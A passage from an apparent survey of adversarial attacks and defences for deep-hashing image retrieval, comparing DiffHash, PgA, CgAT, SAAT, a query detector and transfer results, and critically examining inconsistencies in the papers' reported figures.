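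| FLICKR-25K, 32 bits | 42.82 | 60.31 | 55.61 | 61.15 | 62.67 |
| FLICKR-25K, 64 bits | 42.82 | 60.44 | 54.23 | 59.43 | 61.33 |
| MS COCO, 16 bits | 24.01 | 38.95 | 57.49 | 48.16 | 62.46 |
| MS COCO, 32 bits | 21.69 | 51.71 | 52.76 | 49.36 | 59.42 |
| MS COCO, 64 bits | 20.15 | 32.51 | 60.24 | 50.44 | 61.49 |

DiffHash came first in seven of the nine settings. Its best result, 79.97% on NUS-WIDE at 32 bits, is 53 points above the result for unmodified queries. PTA won on NUS-WIDE at 16 bits and THA on FLICKR-25K at 16 bits. The developers attribute both losses to the difficulty of fitting detailed meaning into short codes. Three of DiffHash's seven wins were by less than 2 points. Its main advantage is consistency. It was never more than 2.2 points behind the best attack, whereas PTA beat THA by 28 points on MS COCO at 64 bits and lost to it by 20 on FLICKR-25K at 16 bits.

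The developers plot the scores of individual queries and write that more than 80% of them exceed 0.9 on NUS-WIDE. This is impossible at 16 bits, because it would put the average above 72% and the reported average is 69.13%. It is possible at 32 and 64 bits, but it would mean that the attack nearly always either succeeds almost completely or does badly. With an average of 79.97%, the remaining fifth of queries could average at most about 40%.

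Some of HUANG's scores in this comparison may not come from a new run. Its 49.36% on MS COCO at 32 bits is identical to the figure that Huang and Shen report for their own CSQ model, although the clean baseline is 21.69% in one paper and 30.43% in the other. Two more of HUANG's scores, in DiffHash's tests on other hashing schemes, match Huang and Shen's table to the second decimal. If DiffHash's developers copied these numbers, the two attacks were tested on different models, and DiffHash's lead over HUANG in those settings is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack.

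It is also unclear what limit applied to DiffHash's own images. The paper states a budget of 8/255 for the comparison, but the algorithm has no clipping step, and Stable Diffusion's decoder does not reproduce a picture exactly even when its latent is unchanged. The paper judges visibility from side-by-side pictures, describing HUANG's images as blurred and distorted and DiffHash's as free of these flaws, and reports no numerical measure such as the root-mean-square change.

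### Which parts of DiffHash matter

The developers also tested each loss alone and in combination, with and without HashAlignNet.

| t-MAP (%) | With HashAlignNet | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| L_attack | 42.35 | 12.63 |
| L_attack and L_recon | 59.45 | 11.79 |
| L_attack and L_attention | 66.80 | 14.11 |
| All three losses | 82.10 | 22.16 |
| L_recon | 1.67 | 0 |
| L_attention | 1.67 | 0 |

HashAlignNet makes the largest difference, 60 points for the full attack. Adding L_attention to L_attack raises the score by 24 points, which supports the view that this term helps the attack as well as protecting the image's appearance. L_recon adds 17 points even though it only limits the change to the latent, similar to the effect of the residual in HUANG.

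The absolute numbers don't fit the rest of the paper. Without L_attack, nothing steers the image towards the target, so its t-MAP should be close to that of an unmodified query. The lowest clean baseline in the paper is 6.74%, but these runs scored 1.67% or exactly 0. A score of 0 means that no query returned any image with its target label. The full attack's 82.10% is also higher than any score in the main comparison. The paper does not name the dataset, and the test was probably different or much smaller, so the order of the rows is more informative than their values.

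### Related work after DiffHash

Later papers apply similar tools to related problems. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (November 2025) uses a diffusion model guided by surrogate models to reconstruct images. *FPAD* (2025, published in a February 2026 journal issue) covers systems that match images with text. It generates adversarial samples from prototype codes and uses them to train models to resist attack.

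*Double Down on Defense* (August 2026) concerns perceptual hashes, which platforms use to recognise copies of pictures they have already banned. The attacker alters a banned picture slightly so that its hash no longer matches, then uploads it again. The attack is untargeted, since any hash far enough from the original will do. The paper proposes a defence that works without retraining the hash model, and it also counts collisions to check whether the stronger hashes begin to match unrelated pictures.

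## Testing attacks on hashing models trained to resist them: PgA, CgAT and SAAT, 2023

Most of the attacks so far ran against hashing models that had learned only from ordinary pictures. Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data, so that the network learns to give them the codes they would have had without the attack. In its standard form, it solves

min over θ of [ max over x' of L(x', θ) ] subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

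where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner step attacks the current network to find the change to each picture that raises the loss L most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. A classifier's loss comes from the picture's label. A hashing model has no output for a label, so the trainer first needs a code that represents what the picture shows.

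The first adversarial training method for hashing, which later papers call ATRDH, came with THA in 2021. Wang and colleagues reported that it made hashing models much more robust. It attacks each training picture towards a randomly chosen target, then penalises the network for differences between the changed picture and the original in Hamming space. Wang, Lin and Li (2022) argue in *CgAT* that a random target does not produce the most harmful change. Two classes usually differ in about half their bits, so a picture that reaches its random target has flipped about 16 bits of a 32-bit code, while an untargeted attack can try to flip all 32.

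### How a weak attack flatters a model

A MAP of 50% under attack shows only that one attack could not push the score lower. Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied Free Adversarial Training, a fast method from image classification, to a CSQ model on CIFAR-10. The method trains on each batch of images m times in a row and updates the weights and the attack together. They then attacked the trained models with 8, 40 and 100 PGD steps.

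| MAP (%) | Unmodified | 8 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| m = 4 | 83.8 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| m = 8 | 76.9 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| m = 16 | 68.3 | 27.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The model with m = 8 keeps more than 40% of its accuracy under the 8-step attack. After 100 steps it scores 13%, little better than the 10% expected from a random list when ten classes are equally common. The model not trained to resist attacks fails after only 8 steps, so testing with too short an attack exaggerates the benefit of that training.

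How robust a model appears depends on the attack's aim as well as its length. Wang and colleagues applied THA's defence to a model trained on NUS-WIDE with the DCH scheme. Their own attack, PgA, lowered its MAP from 70.50% to 21.65%. SDHA, an untargeted attack that pushes a query away from its related images, lowered it only to 46.28%, so a test with SDHA alone would have made the model look fairly robust. On undefended 32-bit CIFAR-10 models, both attacks lowered MAP to about 0.5%, so tests on undefended models can't be used to tell which attack is stronger.

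### PgA and the pharos code

PgA, the pharos-guided attack, is an untargeted attack designed for measuring robustness. For each query, it divides a labeled image collection into related images, which share at least one label with the query, and unrelated images, which share none. Let p1, p2, … be the codes of the related images and n1, n2, … those of the unrelated ones. The best code for the attacked query is far from the first group and close to the second:

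maximise over b' the sum Σi Σj [ui·d(b', pi) − vj·d(b', nj)],

where ui and vj are weights. Flipping every bit of a code turns a distance d into K − d, so the opposite code b* = −b' minimises the same sum. By the inner-product formula, that sum equals a constant minus

½ b* · Σi Σj (ui·pi − vj·nj).

It is smallest when each bit of b* has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the double sum, so

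b* = sign(Σi Σj (ui·pi − vj·nj)).

This is the pharos code, and PgA moves the query as far from it as possible. The double sum counts each related code once for every unrelated image, and each unrelated code once for every related image. Dividing by the number of pairs leaves the average related code minus the average unrelated code, so the two groups have equal influence even when a query has 200 related and 9,800 unrelated images.

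The toasters and kettles from the ProS-GAN example show why the unrelated images matter. The three toasters have the codes (+, +, +, −), (+, +, −, +) and (+, −, +, +), and all three kettles have (+, +, +, +). The query is a picture with the first toaster's code.

- HAG moves away from the query's own code. If it flips every bit, the query reaches (−, −, −, +), which is 2 bits from the other two toasters and 3 from the kettles. The search returns toasters first.
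- A vote over the toasters alone gives (+, +, +, +). Its opposite is 3 bits from every toaster and 4 from every kettle, so the search again returns toasters first.
- The averages differ by (0, −⅔, −⅔, −⅔), so with ties going to +1 the pharos code is (+, −, −, −). Its opposite is 2 bits from every toaster and 1 from every kettle, and the search returns kettles first.

The weights allow for partial matches on multi-label datasets. An unrelated image always has weight 1. A related image's weight is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of labels it shares with the query, divided by the sum of the two images' label counts. For a query labeled dog and car, an image labeled dog, car and beach has weight 4/5.

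PgA also gives more weight to bits that still agree with the pharos code and drops bits that have flipped far enough. These refinements lowered MAP by at most 1.5 points and raised it slightly in one case, so nearly all of the attack's strength comes from the pharos code. Computing this code requires the model's weights and a labeled collection, which a company testing its own model would have but an outsider usually would not.

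### Strength and speed

Wang and colleagues tested PgA on DPH models with an AlexNet backbone, before and after THA's defence. These are the MAP scores for 32-bit codes; a lower score means a stronger attack.

| MAP (%) | FLICKR-25K, undefended | NUS-WIDE, undefended | MS COCO, undefended | FLICKR-25K, defended | NUS-WIDE, defended | MS COCO, defended | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
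| Unmodified | 81.35 | 76.72 | 57.93 | 73.34 | 65.90 | 50.87 | – |
| DHTA | 32.63 | 26.01 | 19.23 | 53.26 | 56.50 | 31.62 | 0.6 |
| THA | 37.54 | 27.21 | 20.65 | 49.94 | 50.92 | 30.52 | 0.06–0.13 |
| ProS-GAN | 76.31 | 34.63 | 53.67 | 73.33 | 67.18 | 51.30 | 2.1–5.1 |
| HAG | 24.37 | 14.32 | 13.59 | 45.58 | 47.46 | 27.49 | 0.6 |
| SDHA | 19.63 | 15.36 | 12.36 | 40.68 | 47.16 | 27.75 | 1.6–1.8 |
| PgA | 15.18 | 11.53 | 9.41 | 33.80 | 42.22 | 21.42 | 0.04 |

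PgA beat SDHA by 3 to 4 points on undefended models and by 5 to 7 on defended ones. It was about 15 times as fast as HAG and DHTA, mainly because it takes 100 steps and they take 2,000. When Wang and colleagues gave every attack 20 PGD steps, all three took about 0.01 seconds, and PgA was still the strongest. The shorter run barely weakened HAG on the undefended FLICKR-25K model, where MAP was 24.95%, but weakened it more on the defended model, where MAP rose from 45.58% to 52.42%.

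The time per image for ProS-GAN includes training its generator, spread over the test queries. It is lower on MS COCO than on FLICKR-25K because MS COCO has 5,000 test queries and FLICKR-25K has 1,000, and it would keep falling with more images.

### Training against the strongest change: CgAT and SAAT

CgAT and SAAT use a similar code for both attack and training, which Wang and colleagues call the center code and Yuan and colleagues the mainstay code. Like the pharos code, both reduce to the difference between the two averages, and only the weights for related images differ. CgAT weights these images equally in its experiments, while SAAT weights them by the cosine similarity of the label lists, which equals the Dice coefficient when both images have the same number of labels.

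CgAT starts from a trained hashing model and repeats these steps for 30 passes through the training set:

1. For each picture in a batch, compute the center code from the stored codes of the training set.
2. Attack the picture with seven PGD steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255, to move its code away from the center code.
3. Update the weights to lower L_ori + λ·L_adv. L_ori is the hashing scheme's usual loss, and L_adv = −(1/K) Σ b*·f(x') pulls the attacked pictures back towards their center codes.
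4. Recompute the stored codes of the batch, because the network has changed.

Since the formula gives the code immediately, the trainer can recompute it after every update, whereas THA would have to keep retraining its PrototypeNet. SAAT has the same two alternating steps and adds a quantization loss on the attacked images. Yuan and colleagues describe SAAT as the first min-max method for deep hashing, but CgAT also has that form.

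The table gives MAP for 32-bit DPSH models from the CgAT experiments. The last column is for an untargeted attack that moves away from the center code for 100 steps.

| MAP (%) | Unmodified | DHTA | HAG | SDHA | Center-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K, no defence | 84.00 | 32.78 | 26.72 | 19.34 | 17.04 |
| FLICKR-25K, THA's defence | 76.65 | 47.25 | 38.24 | 39.18 | 27.96 |
| FLICKR-25K, CgAT | 77.12 | 53.68 | 49.91 | 53.42 | 37.89 |
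| NUS-WIDE, no defence | 82.20 | 23.38 | 17.18 | 17.82 | 9.93 |
| NUS-WIDE, THA's defence | 70.38 | 47.96 | 47.17 | 46.14 | 30.83 |
| NUS-WIDE, CgAT | 72.05 | 64.56 | 64.62 | 64.22 | 54.36 |
| MS COCO, no defence | 60.50 | 21.34 | 9.22 | 10.07 | 8.87 |
| MS COCO, THA's defence | 48.04 | 35.74 | 29.18 | 29.47 | 22.57 |
| MS COCO, CgAT | 54.13 | 44.15 | 47.40 | 40.37 | 34.15 |

CgAT beat THA's defence in every column, including the one for unmodified queries. It still lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 14 points across the three datasets and code lengths, more than the slight decrease Wang and colleagues describe. Under the center-code attack, the CgAT model kept three quarters of its clean score on NUS-WIDE but only half on FLICKR-25K.

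CgAT's abstract reports a gain of 18.61 points over THA's defence on FLICKR-25K, which is an average under the SDHA attack. That average includes a 64-bit result where SDHA evidently failed, leaving MAP at 69.91% while the supposedly weaker HAG attack reduced it to 50.85%. Under the center-code attack at 32 bits, the gain was about 10 points. Even this test may favour CgAT, because CgAT trained its models against the same attack with fewer steps, and an attack with a different aim might do more damage.

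THA's defence had almost no effect for a CSQ model on NUS-WIDE, where MAP under HAG was 18.34% with the defence and 19.91% without it. With CgAT, MAP under HAG was 46.30% for CSQ and 58% to 68% for the other four hashing schemes in that test.

Yuan and colleagues tested SAAT on DPH models with their own untargeted attack, which is close to PgA. Averaged over four code lengths, SAAT raised MAP under this attack from 15% to 40% on FLICKR-25K, from 12% to 50% on NUS-WIDE and from 11% to 32% on MS COCO. These results are 7 to 12 points higher than with THA's defence. SAAT lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 12 points on FLICKR-25K, 5 to 9 on MS COCO and 16 to 18 on NUS-WIDE. On NUS-WIDE, its clean accuracy was also 4 to 7 points lower than with THA's defence.

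Neither paper compares CgAT with SAAT, but both test DPSH models with a VGG-11 backbone on NUS-WIDE. THA's defence scored much the same in both papers (about 70% clean, 31% to 34% under the strongest attack). In this setting, CgAT scored 72.05% clean and 54.36% under attack, compared with 76.70% and 44.39% for SAAT. CgAT therefore seems to gain more robustness than SAAT but lose more clean accuracy, though code lengths or training details may differ.

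The balance between clean accuracy and robustness can also shift with code length within one method. Wang and colleagues trained models on NUS-WIDE against PgA, with a loss like CgAT's. When the codes grew from 16 to 64 bits, clean MAP fell from 70.51% to 62.34%, and MAP under PgA rose from 26.72% to 49.70%. At 16 bits, their model with THA's defence had a higher MAP under PgA, 37.48%.

### Targeted attacks on trained models

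The CgAT and PgA papers use only ordinary MAP to score targeted attacks, but Yuan and colleagues also report t-MAP for SAAT. The table shows the range over four code lengths under their targeted attack, which moves the query towards the mainstay code of the target label.

| t-MAP (%) | No defence | THA's defence | SAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 88.6–89.1 | 78.7–79.5 | 70.0–79.7 |
| NUS-WIDE | 70.7–74.3 | 51.1–56.3 | 38.7–42.0 |
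| MS COCO | 55.8–58.0 | 42.2–44.9 | 36.3–37.8 |

They give no t-MAP baseline for unmodified queries, but ProS-GAN's t-MAP can serve as a rough substitute. ProS-GAN hardly lowered the MAP of models with THA's defence, so its images probably behave almost like unmodified queries there. Its t-MAP on those models was about 49% on FLICKR-25K, 29% on NUS-WIDE and 23% on MS COCO. Compared with these figures, the targeted attack still gained 20 to 30 points against SAAT on FLICKR-25K, but only 10 to 15 on the other two datasets.

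ProS-GAN's failure against defended models was most striking on NUS-WIDE. It cut the score of an undefended 32-bit DPSH model to 29.84%, but the CgAT model still scored 71.07%, about the same as on unmodified queries. The running times suggest that Wang and colleagues trained a new generator for each defended model, so the attack probably didn't fail just because a generator trained on one model transferred poorly to another.

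### Universal and diffusion-based attacks

The experiments with CgAT, PgA and SAAT do not include a universal perturbation or a diffusion-based attack. UTAP, HUANG and DiffHash came later. Huang and Shen tested HUANG against input defences such as JPEG compression. The newer defences in *FPAD* and *Double Down on Defense* cover image-text search and perceptual hashes instead.

In principle, adversarial training should also help against universal perturbations. A fixed pattern within 8/255 is one of the changes the inner step could have chosen for each picture, so it cannot do more harm than the worst change within that limit for the same picture. This argument depends on the inner step finding something close to the worst change and the attacker keeping to the same limit. But UTAP allows 16/255, and AdvHash's patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

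### Detecting attacked queries

Given how poorly adversarial training did in their own test, Xiao and colleagues chose to detect attacked queries and reject them. Their detector needs no examples of attacks and no retraining. It sets three thresholds on honest pictures and rejects a query if any of these checks fails:

1. The query's average Hamming distance to its top results is unusually large, as happens after an untargeted attack.
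2. The total gap between the network's real-valued outputs and the bits is unusually small. A targeted attack keeps pushing the outputs towards +1 or −1, while honest pictures leave a visible gap.
3. The outputs change too much when the detector blurs the picture.

The third check requires a second pass through the network and a second search, but the whole detection process took less than 50 milliseconds per picture on average. With the thresholds set to reject 5% of benign queries, the detector missed 0.34% of the adversarial images made by DHTA on ImageNet, 1.12% on MS COCO and 1.29% on NUS-WIDE. It missed less than 0.5% of images from an untargeted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

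These attackers did not know about the detector. Xiao and colleagues also tested one who did, and who minimised

d(f(x'), ht) − λ1·‖h(x') − f(x')‖₁ + λ2·d(f(blur(x')), f(x')).

The first term brings the query close to the codes of real images, the second widens the gap between outputs and bits, and the third makes the outputs robust to blurring. The last two terms tend to conflict, probably because outputs near zero change sign easily when the image changes. At the attacker's best setting, the detection rate fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of the attempts met the attacker's objective.

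In a second test, with changes of up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, the detector caught the following share of the attacks.

| Detected (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of honest queries rejected | 95.6 | 88.2 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| 20% of honest queries rejected | 97.9 | 91.8 | 67.4 | 79.0 |

The blur check alone caught less than 5% on every dataset. On MS COCO, more than half of the informed attacks went undetected even though the detector rejected one legitimate search in ten, a rate that few search services could accept. The budget was 32/255, four times that of the first tests, so an informed attacker limited to 8/255 would probably do worse. Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks that compute a separate change for each picture. HUANG's images might pass the blur check more often than DHTA's, since they kept most of their effect under smoothing in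 Huang and Shen's tests.

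## How gradient and generative attacks compare, and how well they transfer

The main attacks on deep hashing differ in their aim, what the attacker must know and how much work each image takes. The last column of the table below gives the average (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, where researchers have measured it, and otherwise the limit on the change to any one value.

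| Attack | Aim | What the attacker optimises | What the attacker needs | Work per image | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAG | untargeted | pixels of each image | the model's weights | 2,000 gradient steps | limit of 8 |
| DHTA | targeted | pixels of each image | the weights, about nine images of the target class | 2,000 gradient steps | average of 2 |
| PTA | targeted | pixels of each image | the weights, a labeled part of the database | many gradient steps | limit of 8 |
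| ProS-GAN | targeted | a generator | the weights, a labeled training set | one pass, after hours of training | average of 5 |
| THA | targeted | a target code, then pixels | the weights, a labeled training set | many gradient steps | limit of 8 |
| NAG | targeted | pixels, with random noise added | a surrogate, one target image | many gradient steps at several noise levels | limit of 32 |
| AdvHash | targeted | one patch per pair of classes | the weights, images of both classes | none once the patch exists | a visible patch |
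| UTAP | untargeted | one pattern for many photographs | a surrogate, photographs of everyone in the database | none once the pattern exists | limit of 16 |
| HUANG | targeted | each image, during denoising | gradients of a hashing model, a target image and its label | about 30 seconds | average of 3 |
| DiffHash | targeted | the latent of each image | a hashing model's codes and features, a written description | about 20 seconds | no measurement |

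Every attack in the table uses gradients, including the generative ones. ProS-GAN uses them only to train its generator. Researchers usually call HUANG and DiffHash generative too because these attacks use diffusion models, but the attacker must still compute gradients for every image. Their computational demands are therefore closer to DHTA's than to ProS-GAN's.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

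Researchers who develop a new attack often rerun DHTA for comparison. Four papers give its t-MAP on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes.

| Experiment | Hashing model | Results scored | Unmodified queries | DHTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | pairwise loss, VGG-11 | first 5,000 | 36.03 | 85.66 | 49.63 |
| Wang and colleagues (ProS-GAN) | DPSH, VGG-11 | all | 55.67 | 75.65 | 19.98 |
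| Huang and Shen | DPSH, backbone not named | not stated | 46.39 | 48.42 | 2.03 |
| *DiffHash* | CSQ, ResNet-50 | first 5,000 | 26.70 | 36.13 | 9.43 |

DHTA scored 12 points higher in Huang and Shen's experiment than in the one reported in *DiffHash*, but its gain over unmodified queries was 7 points smaller. Ranking the attacks by their developers' own figures is also misleading. In this setting, those figures are 85.66% for DHTA, 79.97% for DiffHash, 78.25% for ProS-GAN and 63.49% for HUANG. DHTA, the oldest attack, ranks first even though each of the other three reportedly beat it in its own developers' experiments.

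The hashing scheme does not explain the differences, because DHTA's results also varied when all four papers tested it against HashNet. At 32 bits, DHTA scored 47.14 points above unmodified queries in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, 18.43 above in the ProS-GAN paper and 2.40 above in Huang and Shen's, but 7.81 below in *DiffHash*.

The backbone is also an unlikely cause. Wang and colleagues attacked AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 models, and DHTA gained 17 to 20 points on each at 32 bits. They did not test ResNet-50, the backbone in *DiffHash*, so results could differ there.

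Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between the results of Bai and colleagues and those in the ProS-GAN paper. A score that covers the whole database includes target images that the model has placed far from the rest of their class, and these lower the average precision. Wang and colleagues also searched with the anchor code, which scored 78.40%. DHTA scored 75.65%, achieving 88% of the gain that a perfect match with the anchor code would have brought. The attack therefore worked well in their test, but had less room to improve the score.

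All four papers used nearly the same perturbation budget (0.032, or 8/255, which is about 0.031). The number of steps matters more, but it doesn't fully explain why DHTA's gains differ between papers. In the ProS-GAN paper, a version of DHTA that takes a single FGSM step gained 11 points on NUS-WIDE, more than the full attack gained in either of the 2025 papers.

The remaining difference is whether the attacked model was known or hidden. When Wang and colleagues made DHTA images on one backbone and used them against another on NUS-WIDE, the gains ranged from −1.2 to 1.4 points. Huang and Shen's 2.03 and DHTA's small gain in their FLICKR-25K test look much more like those results than like any white-box result. The 9.43 in *DiffHash* is harder to classify, and neither Huang and Shen's paper nor *DiffHash* names a surrogate model.

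Huang and Shen's results for single-step DHTA are inconclusive. They report scores of 36.25% on NUS-WIDE and 28.33% on MS COCO for DPSH models, both well below the scores for unmodified queries. But both figures are identical to those they report for full DHTA against HashNet, so they may be in the wrong table.

### What a generator adds when the attacker has the model

The ProS-GAN paper allows a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues tested gradient attacks and the generator on the same 32-bit VGG-11 models. They also searched with the target codes themselves. The changes and times below are for NUS-WIDE.

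| | FLICKR-25K, t-MAP (%) | NUS-WIDE, t-MAP (%) | MS COCO, t-MAP (%) | Average change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA, 1 step | 80.18 | 66.78 | 51.44 | 7.9 | 0.020 |
| DHTA, 100 steps | 88.65 | 77.26 | 64.50 | 6.6 | 0.280 |
| DHTA, 2,000 steps | 88.35 | 75.65 | 63.22 | 2.0 | 5.601 |
| Anchor code itself | 88.68 | 78.40 | 64.41 | – | – |
| ProS-GAN | 91.10 | 78.25 | 71.65 | 4.8 | 0.005 |
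| Prototype code itself | 92.91 | 81.34 | 71.93 | – | – |

DHTA with 100 steps scored within about a point of the anchor code on all three datasets, so a stronger optimiser could hardly have done better with that target. ProS-GAN uses a better target, the prototype code. On MS COCO, it beat the 2,000-step attack by 8.4 points. The prototype code beat the anchor code by 7.5 points there, so nearly all of ProS-GAN's lead came from the code. On the other two datasets, the generator's images scored 2 to 3 points below the prototype code.

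Gradient attacks such as THA can use the same kind of code, so in the white-box setting the generator itself improves speed more than accuracy. DHTA's 100-step version changed pixels about three times as much on average as its 2,000-step version, and ProS-GAN's changes were in between. Giving the generator's reconstruction loss more weight makes the changes fainter but lowers the t-MAP.

### When training a generator pays off

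*DiffHash* reports timings for four attacks on NUS-WIDE. ProS-GAN took 36,031 seconds to train, about ten hours, and then 0.06 seconds per image. DiffHash took 19.52 seconds per image and HUANG 30.11. If n is the number of images, ProS-GAN becomes cheaper than DiffHash when

36,031 + 0.06n < 19.52n,

which means more than about 1,850 images. Against HUANG the point comes at about 1,200 images. The developers of DiffHash present it as much more efficient than ProS-GAN because it avoids extensive training, but this is true only for smaller jobs.

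Diffusion attacks look less attractive next to ordinary gradient attacks, which *DiffHash* leaves out of its timings. The next table adds the times Wang and colleagues measured for DHTA on NUS-WIDE.

| Images to change | ProS-GAN | DHTA, 100 steps | DHTA, 2,000 steps | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours | 28 seconds | 9 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 47 minutes | 16 hours | 54 hours |
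| 1,000,000 | 27 hours | 78 hours | 65 days | 226 days |

The time comparison is rough because the DHTA times come from an older graphics card and a different backbone, but DiffHash took about 70 times as long per image as DHTA with 100 steps. A generator takes less total time, including training, than the 100-step attack only after about 160,000 images, and less than the 2,000-step attack after about 6,500. An advertiser with a few hundred pictures would have no reason to train a generator unless it transferred better to the search engine's hidden model.

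These figures leave out some of the preparation. *DiffHash* gives no training time for its own attack, although the attacker has to train HashAlignNet and have a language model write about 25,000 image descriptions for it. Each hour of this preparation lowers the break-even point with ProS-GAN by about 185 images. The attacker also has to retrain both attacks for each new hashing model.

*DiffHash* lists 35,544 seconds of training and 0.05 seconds per image for THA, almost the same as for ProS-GAN. This is puzzling because the published THA has no generator to train and optimises each image separately.

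### Three kinds of transfer

An attack's speed matters less if it fails on the model the attacker faces. *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* argues that researchers overestimate the robustness of hashing models because they have not studied targeted attacks on hidden models enough. A hidden model can differ from the surrogate model in code length, backbone or hashing scheme, and some of these differences make transfer harder than others.

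*Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (2021) describes CIBA, a related attack that plants doctored images in a hashing model's training set so that a trigger pattern on a later query retrieves the target class. Poisoning is a different threat from gradient and generative attacks because the attacker influences the model's training. The experiments change the hashing scheme, code length and architecture one at a time, so it is possible to see which change weakens the attack. In one setting, CIBA's t-MAP stayed above 40% on hidden ResNet models.

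Changing only the code length usually weakens the attack only slightly. In the NUS-WIDE tests by Wang and colleagues, images made for 12-bit models scored 0.7 to 5.5 points lower on 32-bit models with the same backbone than images made for those 32-bit models. In the other direction, the loss was 0.7 to 3.9 points. This holds for both DHTA and ProS-GAN. A new code length replaces only the hash layer, and the backbone starts from the same pretrained weights, so the two models probably compute very similar features. However, the losses were much larger for SAAT's images in Huang and Shen's test and for AdvHash's patches on ResNet50.

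Changing the backbone weakens the attacks far more. On NUS-WIDE with 12-bit codes, ProS-GAN gained 5.0 to 8.7 points on backbones it had not trained on, compared with 17 to 22 on the one it had trained on. DHTA gained almost nothing. ProS-GAN did better on FLICKR-25K and MS COCO, but lost between about a quarter and three quarters of its white-box gain.

The evidence is least consistent for transfer between hashing schemes. UTAP's perturbations transferred fairly well between HashNet and CSQ models with the same backbone, but those attacks were untargeted. *DiffHash* reports the most extensive results for targeted attacks.

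### DiffHash's transfer tables as gains

*DiffHash* compares seven attacks on DPH, HashNet and DPSH models with a ResNet-50 backbone and 32-bit codes. The table below shows the change in t-MAP, in points, for six of these attacks relative to unmodified queries.

| Dataset, scheme | Unmodified t-MAP (%) | DHTA | ProS-GAN | THA | PTA | HUANG | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, DPH | 54.03 | 2.73 | 6.52 | 6.75 | 6.88 | 6.02 | 7.08 |
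| NUS-WIDE, HashNet | 61.98 | −7.81 | 1.79 | 1.43 | −1.54 | −5.87 | 2.23 |
| NUS-WIDE, DPSH | 65.34 | −7.91 | 1.03 | 5.91 | −4.49 | −1.85 | 1.85 |
| FLICKR-25K, DPH | 38.81 | 1.52 | 0.38 | −3.59 | 7.77 | 16.45 | 18.23 |
| FLICKR-25K, HashNet | 43.06 | 0.77 | 0.66 | −2.72 | 9.07 | 11.55 | 17.43 |
| FLICKR-25K, DPSH | 47.70 | 4.31 | −3.04 | −8.98 | 14.85 | 9.24 | 11.39 |
| MS COCO, DPH | 17.35 | −2.11 | 5.18 | 2.13 | 7.08 | 25.76 | 42.82 |
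| MS COCO, HashNet | 24.11 | 2.12 | −0.35 | −0.14 | 5.15 | 18.80 | 29.28 |
| MS COCO, DPSH | 29.59 | 4.79 | 10.20 | −1.07 | 12.46 | 19.91 | 22.63 |

DiffHash reportedly maintains a t-MAP of about 60% across the three datasets. Its scores range from 52% to 67%, but unmodified queries score from 17% to 65%, so the gain from the attack varies. Against DPSH, it was 1.85 points on NUS-WIDE and 22.63 on MS COCO. DiffHash clearly outperforms the other attacks on MS COCO, but no attack gained more than about 7 points on NUS-WIDE.

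HUANG's losses on NUS-WIDE come from comparing scores and baselines from different experiments. The scores that match Huang and Shen's own table are 56.11% against HashNet and 63.49% against DPSH. These are 22.26 and 17.10 points higher than the scores for Huang and Shen's unmodified queries, but 5.87 and 1.85 points lower than the baselines in *DiffHash*.

*DiffHash* does not say whether its developers reran every attack against each scheme or reused images made on the CSQ model. The weak results for older attacks suggest reuse. ProS-GAN gained only 1.79 points against HashNet on NUS-WIDE here, compared with 21.55 in Wang and colleagues' white-box test. But reuse would make DiffHash's own results hard to explain, because reused images should normally do worse on other models than on the one they were made for. On MS COCO, DiffHash gained 42.82 points against DPH, more than the 37.73 it gained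 against the CSQ model in the main comparison.

A second table is presented as evidence that the attacks transfer to other backbones in a black-box setting. Unmodified queries scored 6.74% to 8.65%, and the attacks raised these scores.

| Points gained | ResNet-18 | ResNet-10 | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA | 2.54 | 2.64 | 4.45 | 3.96 | 3.46 |
| ProS-GAN | 40.57 | 37.30 | 34.50 | 38.50 | 34.71 |
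| THA | 30.40 | 28.71 | 25.63 | 30.66 | 26.55 |
| PTA | 40.03 | 38.53 | 37.63 | 38.74 | 33.54 |
| HUANG | 25.58 | 34.73 | 43.66 | 42.54 | 41.81 |
| DiffHash | 56.79 | 57.18 | 59.63 | 54.39 | 53.59 |

The paper does not name the surrogate, dataset, hashing scheme or code length for this table. The clean baseline is far below any in its other comparisons, so the setting must differ in some way. DiffHash's gains on these supposedly hidden backbones all exceed its best gain in the main comparison, 53.27 points. A low baseline leaves more room for improvement, but it does not explain why a transfer attack would lose so little. The results also vary little between hidden ResNet and AlexNet models, whereas the choice of backbone made a large difference in the ProS-GAN and UTAP experiments.

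In the table, DHTA gained less than 5 points on every backbone, while the other five attacks gained at least 25. DHTA was therefore by far the weakest attack under the conditions tested, though those conditions are unclear.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Research on image classifiers has faced the same problem for longer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and reran many of them under common settings, with 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and, by default, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The hidden models included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. The paper mentions image retrieval only briefly, and its benchmark includes no hashing model.

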